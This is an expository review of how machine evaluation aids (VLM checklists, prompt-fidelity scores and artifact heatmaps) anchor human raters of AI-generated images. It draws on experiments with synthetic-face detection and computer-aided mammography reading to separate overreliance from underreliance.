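# Anchoring and overreliance when human raters of generated images are shown machine evaluation aids

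## What image raters judge, what the aids show them, and how deference is measured

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Automatic measures of picture quality have known faults, so researchers and companies also pay people, called raters, to judge generated images. A rater may see only the image and its prompt, or may also see a rating aid, which displays a machine evaluation of the image. The aid may be answers from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text; a score for how well the image matches the prompt; or a coloured overlay on regions that a model flags as possibly faulty.

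An aid can point out a sixth finger that a rater would have overlooked. It can also draw her towards a wrong answer, or make her less watchful in the parts of the image where it marks nothing. In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgement. A rater overrelies on an aid when she does worse with it than without it on the items where the aid is wrong. Both matter because raters' judgements are used to rank generators and to train later ones.

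### The rater's task

Raters mostly judge how good an image looks and whether it shows what the prompt asked for. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found human evaluation in 20 of them. Of those 20, 18 asked about overall quality and 14 about relevance to the prompt. Ten had raters choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a scale of 3 or 5 points. Comparing images is easier for raters and gives steadier results than scoring them, but a score can be interpreted without reference to another image. Otani and colleagues use "fidelity" for resemblance to a real photograph and "alignment" for the match with the text. "Prompt fidelity" is a more explicit term for what they call alignment.

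Liang, He and colleagues (2023) describe a fuller version of the job in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their raters examined the image, read the prompt, and clicked on every place that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt. They then clicked on the words of the prompt that the image failed to show, and scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Implausible places, such as extra fingers, melted edges or a floating lamp, are called artifacts. Artifacts were common in 2023, and only about 10% of the images in the collection the study drew on had none.

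Raters do this work fast and often disagree. In the main study by Otani and colleagues, the median time per image was 18 seconds and the pay was five cents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With ordinary scale labels, alpha was 0.07 for the match with the prompt and 0.18 for realism. More specific wording raised these figures to 0.26 and 0.39, and a pool of workers with a record of good performance reached 0.44 and 0.53. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, agreement fell to 0.19 and 0.13. This much disagreement is a good reason to want an aid. It probably also makes ratings easier to influence with a displayed number, since a rater without a firm view has little reason to reject it.

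People do very well on conspicuous faults. In *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three raters correctly answered essentially all the multiple-choice questions about clear, isolated artifacts. So an aid can help only with faults that are small, crowded or hard to name.

Human ratings are used to rank image generators and to train them. Small differences matter in rankings. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *GenEval 2* that papers on new generators usually claim gains of 2 to 3 points over the previous best, so a modest bias in the ratings could reverse the order. For training, developers fit a reward model to predict human ratings, then tune a generator to score well on it. Liang and colleagues also used predicted scores to select images for fine-tuning, and predicted fault regions as masks for repainting parts of an image. If an aid biases the ratings, that bias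 carries over to the reward model and then to the generated images.

### How the three aids are made

The first aid is a checklist. TIFA, a method that Kamath and colleagues describe and build on, starts with a language model that turns the prompt into questions with known answers. A VLM then answers each question from the image. If there are N questions, aᵢ is the expected answer to question i and âᵢ the VLM's answer, the overall score is the share of matches:

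score = (1/N) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Kamath and colleagues identify seven checkable elements in the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", including the two counts, the colour, the material and the spatial relation. An evaluation aid could show a rater all seven with a tick or a cross beside each.

Omissions in the questions matter as much as the VLM's errors. Kamath and colleagues warn that a language model may not cover all of a long prompt, and an element without a question can never receive a cross. Questions can also miss what matters in the prompt. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) reports that for the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", one well-known method produced the question "Is there another person?", which is nearly useless even when the tick beside it is correct.

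*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) adds visible evidence to the checklist. For a counting question, the system draws a box around each object, has a VLM check that the boxes fit, and tries again if they don't. A fixed script then counts the boxes. The system was built to grade generators automatically, but a rater could also check the boxes herself, unlike a bare "yes".

The second aid is a single fidelity score. VQAScore, which Lin and his collaborators introduced, puts one question to a VLM and reads off the probability that it gives to the answer "Yes":

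score = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?")

The score is between 0 and 1. Lin prefers this to asking a model directly for a rating out of 100, because models tend to give most images a similar rating, such as 90. He also shows that the score can be used without a rater to pick the best of three candidate images.

Kamath and colleagues combine the checklist with the probability in Soft-TIFA, which averages the probabilities of the expected answers to one question per element. The score depends a good deal on the type of average. In an invented example, an image has two elements that are clearly present (probability 0.95 each) and one that is almost certainly absent (0.10). The arithmetic mean is 0.67, but the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to a single low value, is 0.45. Plain TIFA, with two matches out of three, also gives 0.67. A rater could therefore see 0.67 or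 0.45 for the same image, and could not tell from either score which element was missing.

The third aid, the artifact heatmap, is predicted by a model trained on human marks. Liang and colleagues turned each click into a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image height, then averaged the maps from the three raters of each image, so a spot that one rater marked has a third of the strength of a spot that all three marked. They trained the model on 16,000 images to predict the averaged map from the image and the prompt, minimising the squared error at each pixel. On test images where the raters had marked something, the predicted artifact maps correlated at 0.556 with the human ones. The model's plausibility scores correlated at 0.693 with the raters' scores, but its prompt-match scores correlated at only 0.474. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later model trained on the same data, raised the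 average correlation over the four scores from 0.586 to 0.741 and also improved the heatmaps.

Averaging makes the faults that every rater notices bright on the map and those that only one careful rater noticed faint. The model therefore learns to mark most strongly the faults that a rater shown its map would mostly see anyway. The faults it leaves unmarked are unlikely to be a random sample, and many will be ones that people also find hard to spot.

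### How often the aids are wrong

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested whether VLM judges notice errors inserted into good images. They generated images for 750 prompts, had an image model insert one error of a chosen kind into each copy (a blue car instead of a red one, a shadow that falls towards the lamp, a misspelt shop sign), and had people confirm that the error was real and deserved a lower score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B then judged the images. When a VLM scored one image at a time, its score did not change in 32% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. When shown the clean and damaged images side by side, it failed to prefer the clean one in 18% to 36% of cases. Scoring each aspect of the image separately helped, and violations of physics or common sense were the hardest to catch. Sometimes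 a VLM named the error in its written explanation but did not lower the score, so a rater shown only the score would not learn that the model had found an error.

Judges of this kind can also score images too highly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered images, for example by brightening them or printing the prompt across them. All eight VLMs they tested gave inflated scores to altered images, and none of the changes they tried to the instructions fully removed the inflation.

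VLMs do worse at judging artifacts, and their results vary more. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 VLMs whether an image had a visible artifact, which part of the scene it was in, which box contained it, and what was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected an artifact in 99.4% of the images that had one, but it answered all four questions correctly on only 53.3% of them and wrongly reported artifacts in about half of ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 reported no artifacts in ordinary photographs, but it detected only 4.6% of real ones. Sixteen of the 20 models detected fewer than half. Three specialised models that mark fault regions were no better at locating artifacts, and the best of them picked the right box on fewer than half of the images. An aid built on Gemini 3.1 Pro would produce many false flags (marks on things that are right), while one built on GPT-5.4 would flag almost nothing, so raters who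 trusted them would make different kinds of mistakes.

An aid's error rate can also change as new generators come out, so validating it on older images does not establish how often it errs on newer ones. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements to audit GenEval, a popular test of prompt fidelity that relies on an object detector. For generators released before the test, its scores were within about 3 points of the human ones. For the much newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score was 75.4 and the human score 93.1, a gap of 17.7 points that came from marking good images as failures. They call this benchmark drift. Newer methods start out more accurate. On the prompts in *GenEval 2*, a randomly chosen correct image outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 91.6% of the time with TIFA, 92.4% with VQAScore and 94.5% with the best form of Soft-TIFA. But VQAScore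 agreed less and less with people on generators released after the VLM it uses, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, Soft-TIFA, may drift too.

How the question is presented to the VLM also makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues tested a VLM on 117 hard questions about generated images, such as whether the dice in a picture sum to 131. It gave the human answer 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with boxes and guide lines. They also compared three VLMs on a larger set of 365 questions, and any two agreed on more than 96%. Their default judge, one of the three, differed from people on about 5% of that set. If the other two err about as often, and all three erred independently on yes/no questions, any two would disagree on roughly 9% of the questions, but they disagreed on only 2% to 3%. Their mistakes must therefore overlap, so a second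 VLM's opinion next to the first would expose fewer errors than if the two erred independently.

### Anchoring, overreliance and underreliance

Whether an aid helps depends on two quantities, each of which needs an unaided group of raters for comparison. One is the raters' accuracy on items where the aid is right. The other is their accuracy on items where it is wrong. Write A for accuracy with the aid and U for accuracy without it, and let p be the share of items on which the aid is right. The total effect is then

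change = p · (A_right − U_right) − (1 − p) · (U_wrong − A_wrong)

Overreliance is a positive value of U_wrong − A_wrong. Underreliance is staying wrong on items where the aid is right, measured as 100% − A_right.

An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A set of images contains 40 artifacts. The aid flags 30 of them and misses 10.

| | Artifacts | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
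|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the aid | 30 | 21 (70%) | 29 (97%) |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| All | 40 | 28 (70%) | 33 (82.5%) |

Total detection rises from 70% to 82.5%, but detection of the unflagged artifacts falls from 70% to 40%, an overreliance of 30 percentage points. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would miss this fall and adopt the aid. There is almost no underreliance, since aided raters miss only one flagged artifact. In the formula, the gain is 0.75 × 26.7 = 20 points and the loss is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, which leaves the net gain of 12.5 points in the bottom row. The net gain depends on the quality of the aid. If raters behaved the same way with an aid that flagged only half of the artifacts, they would end up about 1.7 points below the unaided group.

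The middle row deserves more weight than its ten artifacts suggest, because these are the faults that the aid missed. A program can log the 30 flagged artifacts without any rater, so what raters add is the faults it misses. Unaided raters found seven of those ten, while aided raters found four. Combining the aid's 30 with the unaided raters' seven would give 37 of the 40 artifacts, compared with the 33 that aided raters found, but it would also include every false flag unchecked. A generator tuned on the aided ratings would be penalized for almost every fault that the aid can detect but for fewer than half of the rest.

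The table contains only real artifacts, so it excludes false flags, where the aid reports an artifact that does not exist and the rater's mistake is to accept it. False flags and missed artifacts should be measured separately, because a rater may be good at dismissing bad flags but poor at searching where the aid has flagged nothing. With a VLM that reports artifacts in half of all clean photographs, false flags could easily be the larger problem.

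Anchoring is easiest to see when ratings are numerical. Suppose that unaided raters give an image 3.0 out of 5 on average, and that raters who first see a machine score of 4.0 give it 3.4. The average has moved 0.4 of the 1.0 point between the unaided rating and the machine score, so the anchor has a weight of 40%. This shift improves the rating if the image deserves a 4 but makes it worse if the image deserves a 2, in which case the anchoring counts as overreliance. Aesthetic ratings usually have no correct score, so researchers can measure how far a fidelity score shifts them but cannot sort the items into those where the aid was right and those where it was wrong.

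### Showing or hiding the model's answer

Some researchers who use VLMs alongside human raters show the raters the VLM's output, and others hide it. Hu and colleagues hid it. They had 41 raters answer 365 questions about generated images, with three raters per question, and took the majority answer. The raters saw the image and the question but not the VLM's answer, any score or the generator's name. Human and automatic verdicts matched on 348 of the 365 questions, or 95.3%. Because the raters could not copy the automatic verdicts, the match is evidence that the automatic grader works, although two or three raters may have made the same mistake as the grader on some questions.

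The other practice is to give people a machine's answer to approve or correct. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and answers about 540 images from existing collections, and human reviewers then checked the answers. The reviewers corrected between 11.7% and 21.9% of the answers for three kinds of question that relied on earlier text, and 42.8% for questions written from the image alone. Accuracy on these last questions ranged from 10% to 42% across the VLMs in the study, compared with 40% to 74% on the original questions. So reviewers who see a model's answer do not automatically approve it. But the correction rate counts only the errors they caught. The number of wrong answers they approved is unknown, and strong agreement among the reviewers does not show that it was small, since they all saw the same proposed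 answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark is about machine errors in spotting artifacts, likewise had people verify regions and defect descriptions that captions and automatic screening suggested. This saves work, and the annotators added the correct region where the suggestions lacked it.

Raters may agree with a displayed answer because they defer to it or because it is correct, so the agreement rate alone cannot measure deference. Suppose a VLM answers 95 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and raters who make no mistakes accept those 95 answers and overturn the other five. Now suppose the VLM answers only 80 correctly, and a second group of raters accepts all 80 along with 15 of the 20 wrong answers. Both groups agree with the VLM 95% of the time, but the first is 100% accurate and the second 85%. Telling the groups apart requires either the true answers or a comparison group that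 never saw the VLM's answers. With direct questioning, the VLM and the raters disagreed on 37 of the 117 hard questions in *GenOlympiad*. Had the raters seen the VLM's answers first, they might have disagreed on fewer, which would have made the VLM appear more accurate.

Few published experiments compare aided and unaided raters of generated images in this way, so much of the relevant evidence comes from similar work: spotting synthetic faces, reading mammograms, marking errors in translations and checking facts. In each task, a person judges an item while seeing a machine's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. These tasks are easier to study than image rating because the researcher usually knows the correct answer. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and an experimenter can plant an error in a translation and see who finds it. However, the tasks differ from image rating in other ways. Radiologists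 have years of training, while crowd workers rating images may have 18 seconds to make a judgement. Cancers are rare in screening, but nine in ten of the images behind the first artifact heatmaps had a fault. A rater who expects faults everywhere may well keep searching after the aid stops flagging them, unlike a reader of mostly healthy scans.

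## Machine verdicts and heatmaps shown to people spotting synthetic faces

Spotting a synthetic face is a narrow version of searching a generated image for artifacts. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) used this task to compare people's judgements when they were unaided, shown a machine verdict, or shown a heatmap.

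### A verdict, a heatmap or both

Boyd and colleagues recruited 1,560 people online, 1,260 of them for the main experiment. Each person classified 18 faces as authentic or synthetic without help, then another 18 with an aid. Each set contained six photographs and two faces from each of six generators. After every choice, participants drew on the image to mark the regions that led to their decision.

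The aid was a sentence giving a detector's verdict, a heatmap laid over the face, or both. The heatmap was a class activation map, a weighted sum of the activity in the last convolutional layer of the detector's network, with red for the regions that counted most. People who saw only the heatmap could not tell whether the red regions had counted towards "synthetic" or "authentic". Some aids came from detectors with ordinary training, which were right on about 50% of the faces. Others came from human-guided detectors, which were right on about 60%. Boyd and colleagues had trained these to give more weight to the regions that people mark.

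Without an aid, participants correctly classified 65.7% of the real faces and 51.9% of the synthetic ones. Since two thirds of the faces were synthetic, overall accuracy was about 56.5%, little better than chance. Accuracy varied widely between generators. Participants identified 94% of the faces from ProGAN, the oldest of the six generators, but only 25% of those from StyleGAN2, which they judged to be real more often than they did actual photographs. They spent no longer on the faces they got right than on those they got wrong.

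Heatmaps did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 56% whether the heatmap appeared alone or with a verdict. With the verdict alone, accuracy rose to 59%, and to 61% when the verdict came from the human-guided detectors. Everyone did the unaided batch first, so practice might explain a small rise, but the people who saw heatmaps had the same practice and did not improve.

Participants agreed with the detector more often when the heatmap accompanied its verdict, although they were less accurate. A little algebra shows where the extra errors fell. Let p be the share of verdicts that are right, R the participants' accuracy where the verdict is right, and W their accuracy where it is wrong. With only two possible answers, anyone who gets a face wrong under a wrong verdict has agreed with that verdict, so

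accuracy = p · R + (1 − p) · W

agreement = p · R + (1 − p) · (1 − W)

accuracy − agreement = (1 − p) · (2W − 1)

The verdicts were the same with and without the heatmap, so p did not change. With p fixed, if accuracy falls while agreement rises, W must have fallen, which means that people accepted more of the wrong verdicts. Adding the heatmap therefore increased overreliance. Boyd and colleagues suggest that knowing both what the AI decided and why made people more confident in it, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The differences are also only a few points, with about 210 people in each combination of detector and aid.

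### How much agreement to expect without any influence

Since agreement alone does not measure deference, it needs a baseline. For a person who ignores the aid and has an unaided accuracy of U,

expected agreement = U · p + (1 − U) · (1 − p)

This assumes independence, meaning that the participant is as accurate on the faces the aid gets right as on those it gets wrong. The calculation is useful because Boyd and colleagues showed the other 300 participants verdicts of a chosen accuracy, with 50 people in each of six runs. In two runs, participants were not told the accuracy of the verdicts, which were right 90% of the time in one run and 10% in the other. In the other four, a line above the face stated an accuracy, which was true in two runs and false in two.

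With U at 56.5%, the expected agreement is 0.565 × 0.9 + 0.435 × 0.1, or about 55%, for the 90% verdicts, and about 45% for the 10% verdicts. The observed agreement was 62.8% and 47.6%, respectively. The last two columns of the table show R and W, calculated from the reported accuracy and agreement using the equations above.

| Verdicts right | Accuracy stated | Participants' accuracy | Agreement expected | Agreement observed | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
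|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 63.2% | 55% | 62.8% | 64% | 52% |
| 10% | none | 56.6% | 45% | 47.6% | 71% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% (true) | 65.2% | 55% | 65.4% | 67% | 49% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 55% | 62.4% | 64% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% (true) | 59.6% | 51% | 55.7% | 63% | 55% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 60.8% | 51% | 59.6% | 67% | 52% |

The independence assumption is fairly safe for the 90% and 10% verdicts, which Boyd and colleagues made up from the true labels. It is less safe for the 60% verdicts, which came from the human-guided detectors. If those detectors and the participants failed on the same faces, they would agree on more than 51% of all faces even if the verdicts had no influence on the participants.

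The good verdicts clearly had an effect. Agreement was nearly 8 points above what chance overlap would produce, about five times the standard error estimated from the spread between participants. With the bad verdicts, the excess was under 3 points, less than twice its standard error. Boyd and colleagues conclude that participants given the bad verdicts ignored the aid. The table is broadly consistent with that, since these participants were right 55% of the time when the verdict was wrong, close to the unaided rate of 56.5%.

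Nobody told participants that the verdicts were bad, so they must have noticed it themselves. Four of the 18 faces came from ProGAN and StarGANv2, whose output people recognised as synthetic at least 90% of the time without help, and an aid that called most of these faces authentic would soon look unreliable. Raters of generated images can check an aid in the same way, using conspicuous artifacts. But the check worked here only because the 10% verdicts were wrong on easy and hard faces alike. An aid that is right about an obvious sixth finger but wrong about a subtle shadow would pass, and raters would then trust it more on the subtle cases it gets wrong.

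Underreliance caused by far the largest loss of accuracy in these runs. The three groups shown verdicts that were 90% accurate scored between 62% and 65%, though copying every verdict would have scored 90%. They still misjudged about a third of the faces where the verdict was right. Overreliance was smaller, at 4 to 8 points, and harder to measure because each person saw only about two wrong verdicts.

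A newer experiment measured overreliance better by making half of the verdicts wrong. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, each with a prediction attributed either to an AI or to humans. The study used faces that most people can classify, and paired each with a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others. People in the AI group gave the predicted answer on an average of 30.5 of the 40 faces with correct predictions and 17.9 of the 40 with incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 67% for people in an earlier study who saw no predictions.

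Pearson and colleagues read the gap between 30.5 and 17.9 as a sign that participants used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful. The expected-agreement calculation does not support this. People who are right 67% of the time and never look at the guidance would match 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the incorrect ones, a gap of 13.6 faces, slightly wider than the 12.6 observed. The guidance raised agreement with both kinds of prediction, by 3.7 faces where it was correct and by 4.7 where it was incorrect. Accuracy rose from 67% to 76% under correct guidance and fell to 55% under incorrect guidance, an overreliance of 12 points. The two effects nearly cancelled, so total accuracy barely changed. The baseline is the weak point in this calculation because it comes from a different sample. Accuracy on the chosen faces had averaged a little over 70% in that earlier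 study, and a baseline that high would make the overreliance larger.

Participants' reports were a poor guide to how much the predictions had swayed them. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. Those who said they had read it but not used it agreed on 43.5. Because half the predictions were right, someone who ignored them would be expected to agree on 40. Agreement did not differ significantly between predictions labelled as coming from an AI (48.4 faces) and those labelled as coming from a human (46.9). A rating team therefore cannot find out whether an aid biases its raters by asking them, and relabelling the aid as a colleague's opinion would probably change little.

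### Telling people how accurate the aid is

The last four rows of the table show what happened when people were told how accurate the verdicts were. Agreement with 60%-accurate verdicts rose from 55.7% to 59.6% when people were told the accuracy was 90%. Agreement with 90%-accurate verdicts fell from 65.4% to 62.4% when people were told the accuracy was 60%. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but each is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the evidence for an effect is weak. Actual accuracy mattered at least as much as stated accuracy, since people agreed more with 90%-accurate verdicts described as 60% accurate than with 60%-accurate verdicts described as 90% accurate.

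Total accuracy went from 59.6% to 60.8% under the false claim of 90%. On the derived figures, accuracy rose by about 4 points where the verdict was right and fell by about 3 where it was wrong. The overall score can therefore make exaggerating an aid's quality look harmless, or even beneficial, while raters accept more of the aid's mistakes.

In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) told 390 people that one AI system wrongly called real faces synthetic 3% of the time and that another did so 30% of the time. Neither system existed, and the verdicts attributed to each were right exactly half the time. Each person judged 32 faces with each system. Beforehand, one of two groups read about harms from synthetic images.

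| Group | Stated false-positive rate | Followed "synthetic" verdicts | Followed "real" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| No reading | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Read about harms | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Read about harms | 30% | 63% | 72% |

In the group without the reading, people who heard of many false alarms followed "synthetic" verdicts less and "real" verdicts more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a system that overcalls fakes rarely misses them, so its "real" verdicts seemed safer. That assumption is sensible for a real detector, but it was wrong for the verdicts in this study.

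The amount by which the last two columns add up to more than 100 measures the total influence of the verdicts. Each kind of verdict appeared equally often on real and synthetic faces, so a person who ignored them would say "real" equally often under either, and the two percentages would add up to 100. In the group without the reading, the excess was 26 points with the 3% claim and 27 with the 30% claim. The stated error rate hardly changed how much the verdicts swayed people, but it made them more likely to answer "real" whichever verdict they saw.

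The group that read about harms behaved differently, following "synthetic" verdicts more often when they had heard of many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to caution, but their check found that the reading had not raised perceived risk (4.78 out of 7, against 4.90 without it), so the difference between the groups has no good explanation. The experiment also had no unaided condition, and people tend to answer "real" anyway, as participants did in the study by Pearson and colleagues. Some of the preference for "real" verdicts will come from that tendency, and some may come from trust in an item that carries no warning.

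A simple model makes the three experiments comparable. Suppose a person copies the machine's verdict on a share s of the faces and judges the rest alone. If the verdicts are right half of the time, the person agrees with them on 50% + s/2 of the faces. Agreement was 57.3% with the ordinary detectors in one set of images from Boyd and colleagues, 60.5% in the AI group of Pearson and colleagues, and between 63% and 68% across the conditions of Zhou and colleagues. Under the model, these figures would correspond to copying about 15%, 21%, and 26% to 35% of the verdicts. People agreed this often even though the verdicts carried no information and, in the study by Zhou and colleagues, even though their average trust in the systems was below the middle of the scale.

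### Whether the heatmap directed attention

Boyd and colleagues compared each drawing with the heatmap the participant had seen, which might show whether the heatmaps affected participants' attention as well as their answers. The drawings were much closer to the maps from human-guided detectors than to those from ordinary detectors. With the heatmap alone, the mean squared error between drawing and map was 0.13 for human-guided detectors and 0.24 for ordinary ones. With the verdict added, it was 0.12 and 0.23.

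This closeness does not show that the maps drew anyone's attention, because the human-guided detectors had learned to weight the regions that people mark. Their maps would resemble human drawings even if nobody looked at the maps. In the unaided batch, people mostly marked the eyes, nose and mouth, so any map that was bright there would match. The closeness also depends on the measure. On structural similarity, an index that compares local patterns and is higher for closer images, the human-guided maps scored 0.14, barely above the 0.12 to 0.13 of the ordinary ones.

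A proper test of whether the map directs attention would compare, for each face, how close the map is to the drawings of people who saw it and to the drawings of people who judged the face unaided. If the map directs attention, the drawings of people who saw it should be closer to it. Boyd and colleagues collected the data for this test, because six people judged every face in the unaided batch, but they report distances only for people who saw the maps. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, since participants drew after choosing and might have copied the red areas to justify an answer they had reached in another way.

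### Newer images and newer heatmaps

The faces in this experiment came from generative adversarial networks (GANs) released between about 2017 and 2021. Newer text-to-image systems have largely abandoned this technique, so the exact percentages are out of date. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from three GANs, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 image generator. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer ones were not always harder to spot.

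The visible faults have also changed. In the images that Guo and colleagues inspected, badly formed teeth appeared in 20% to 50% of the faces from StyleGAN3 and in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces and in none from the GANs. StyleGAN3 skin also had small oval or diamond-shaped textures that are hard to see without magnification. A heatmap over such a patch helps only a person who can zoom in, and Boyd and colleagues had shrunk their faces to 336 pixels across.

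More recent studies have compared where people and detectors find evidence of generation. In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2024) had 200 people judge photographs and generated scenes and select the squares of a three-by-three grid that had influenced their judgment. For generated images, the correlation between people's squares and a detector's map was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. People chose distinct objects and obvious artifacts, while the detector responded to fine detail and edges. Its map for most generated images looked like uniform noise.

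Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to click on traces of generation in 52 images and explain their choices, then compared the clicks with maps from 16 methods and four detectors. When they grouped the clicks by the reason given, even the best match was modest. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, it was 0.38 for errors of shape and anatomy, 0.25 for violations of physics and 0.22 for nonsense lettering, all errors an image rater would want help with. The maps matched the clicks less well in images from DALL-E 2, which had the crudest faults, than in the other images.

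Heatmaps that overlap poorly with human clicks might still be acceptable if they showed what the detector used. Poletti and colleagues assume they do, citing the papers that introduced the methods. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blurring the regions each map ranked highest and comparing the change in the detector's score with the change from blurring random regions. Of 17 maps, eight beat the random control on fully generated images and twelve on photographs with a local edit. None of the gradient-based relatives of the class activation map beat it on either type of image. With an earlier detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat the random control.

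Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, reports more favorable results for one such method, Grad-CAM. On two convolutional networks, its maps reflected the detector's evidence better for generators on which the detector was better at telling real from fake, with a correlation of 0.94. The two studies used different networks and tests, so they need not conflict. Both suggest that a weak detector yields a poor map. Boyd and colleagues' detectors were right on 50% to 60% of the faces, so their heatmaps may have failed to help partly because they contained little information.

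A faithful heatmap can still be useless to a person if the detector relies on evidence people can't see. The first detector Kuturin and colleagues trained scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, but its score fell to 0.7254 when they saved the synthetic images in the same file format as the photographs. Much of its evidence had been traces of file compression, which are invisible to people and have no particular location in the image. An accurate map of that evidence would colour parts of the image where nothing looks wrong.

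An artifact heatmap like the one Liang and colleagues trained on raters' clicks differs from a detector's evidence map because it predicts where a person would see a fault. A rater who sees a red patch over a hand can count the fingers and accept or reject the mark. If the patch comes from an evidence map instead, she may find nothing wrong with the hand and still not know whether the map is wrong, because the detector may have responded to something too fine for her to see.

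The uncoloured areas also mean different things on the two kinds of map. On an evidence map, they had little effect on the verdict but may still contain an obvious fault, such as a sixth finger. On an artifact heatmap, they are where the model expects no visible fault, so raters may be tempted to skip them. The 2022 null result for heatmaps is therefore weak evidence about artifact heatmaps, which should help more with flagged errors, because raters can check them, but may do more harm to the search for unflagged ones.

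Direct evidence on newer images remains scarce. Poletti and colleagues, like Moeßner and Adel, collected people's own marks without showing them the maps, and Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with people. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of people judging deepfake videos, lists detector probabilities, uncertainty displays and explanatory feedback among the topics for future experiments.

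## What people conclude when nothing is flagged: mammograms and labelled images

When an aid fails to flag an error, a rater may never see it because she searches the unflagged parts of the image less. Or she may see the error but decide that it is not worth reporting, because she takes the missing flag as a sign that nothing is wrong and demands more evidence than she would without the aid.

The chance that she reports an unflagged error is the product of two probabilities:

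P(report) = P(notice) · P(report | notice)

Here P(report | notice) is the chance that she reports an error once she has noticed it. In an invented example, unaided raters notice 80% of the small artifacts in a set and report 90% of those, so they report 72% of the artifacts. When an aid leaves these artifacts unflagged, raters report only 36%. They may have noticed half as many (40% × 90%), or they may have noticed just as many and dismissed more than half of them (80% × 45%). The remedy depends on which happened. Raters who search too little need more time or a reason to zoom in, while raters who dismiss what they see need to know which faults the aid cannot detect.

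### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In mammography, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places that may be cancerous, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what readers do when the software is wrong. In an earlier British trial with 50 readers, the marks had not significantly changed overall accuracy. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers respond to a missing mark.

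Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong parts of the mammogram for 11, and marked nothing for nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial, mostly radiologists and trained radiographers, read all 60 cases with the marks. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers had used the marks in the trial. To find out whether the new cases were harder, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge them without marks, and this group recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

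| Case | Number of cases | Correct decisions without marks | Correct decisions with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 88% | 94% |

The largest difference, 25 points, was for cancers on mammograms without any marks. Differences between the readers probably explain some of this, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign people to the two groups at random. The unaided group also did 9 points better on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the other group. If the aided readers were 9 points weaker on every kind of cancer, that would leave 16 of the 25 points unexplained for the unmarked cancers, and 4 of the 13 for cancers with marks elsewhere. If the correct marks did help,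 the aided readers were weaker by more than 9 points, and even less is left unexplained.

Some of the cancers were also probably undetectable. Six experienced readers re-examined the images, knowing where the cancers were, and Alberdi and colleagues excluded six of the cancers based on their comments. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, aided readers recalled 33% and unaided readers 54%, still a gap of 21 points.

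Aided readers were also less likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms had no marks (6%, compared with 12% for unaided readers). Clearance and less search would both produce this pattern, since a reader who barely looks finds fewer harmless oddities as well as fewer cancers. Better evidence for clearance comes from the earlier trial, where the same people read each case with and without the software. Readers who were unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it. Alberdi and colleagues found no such shift for cancers, and suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance.

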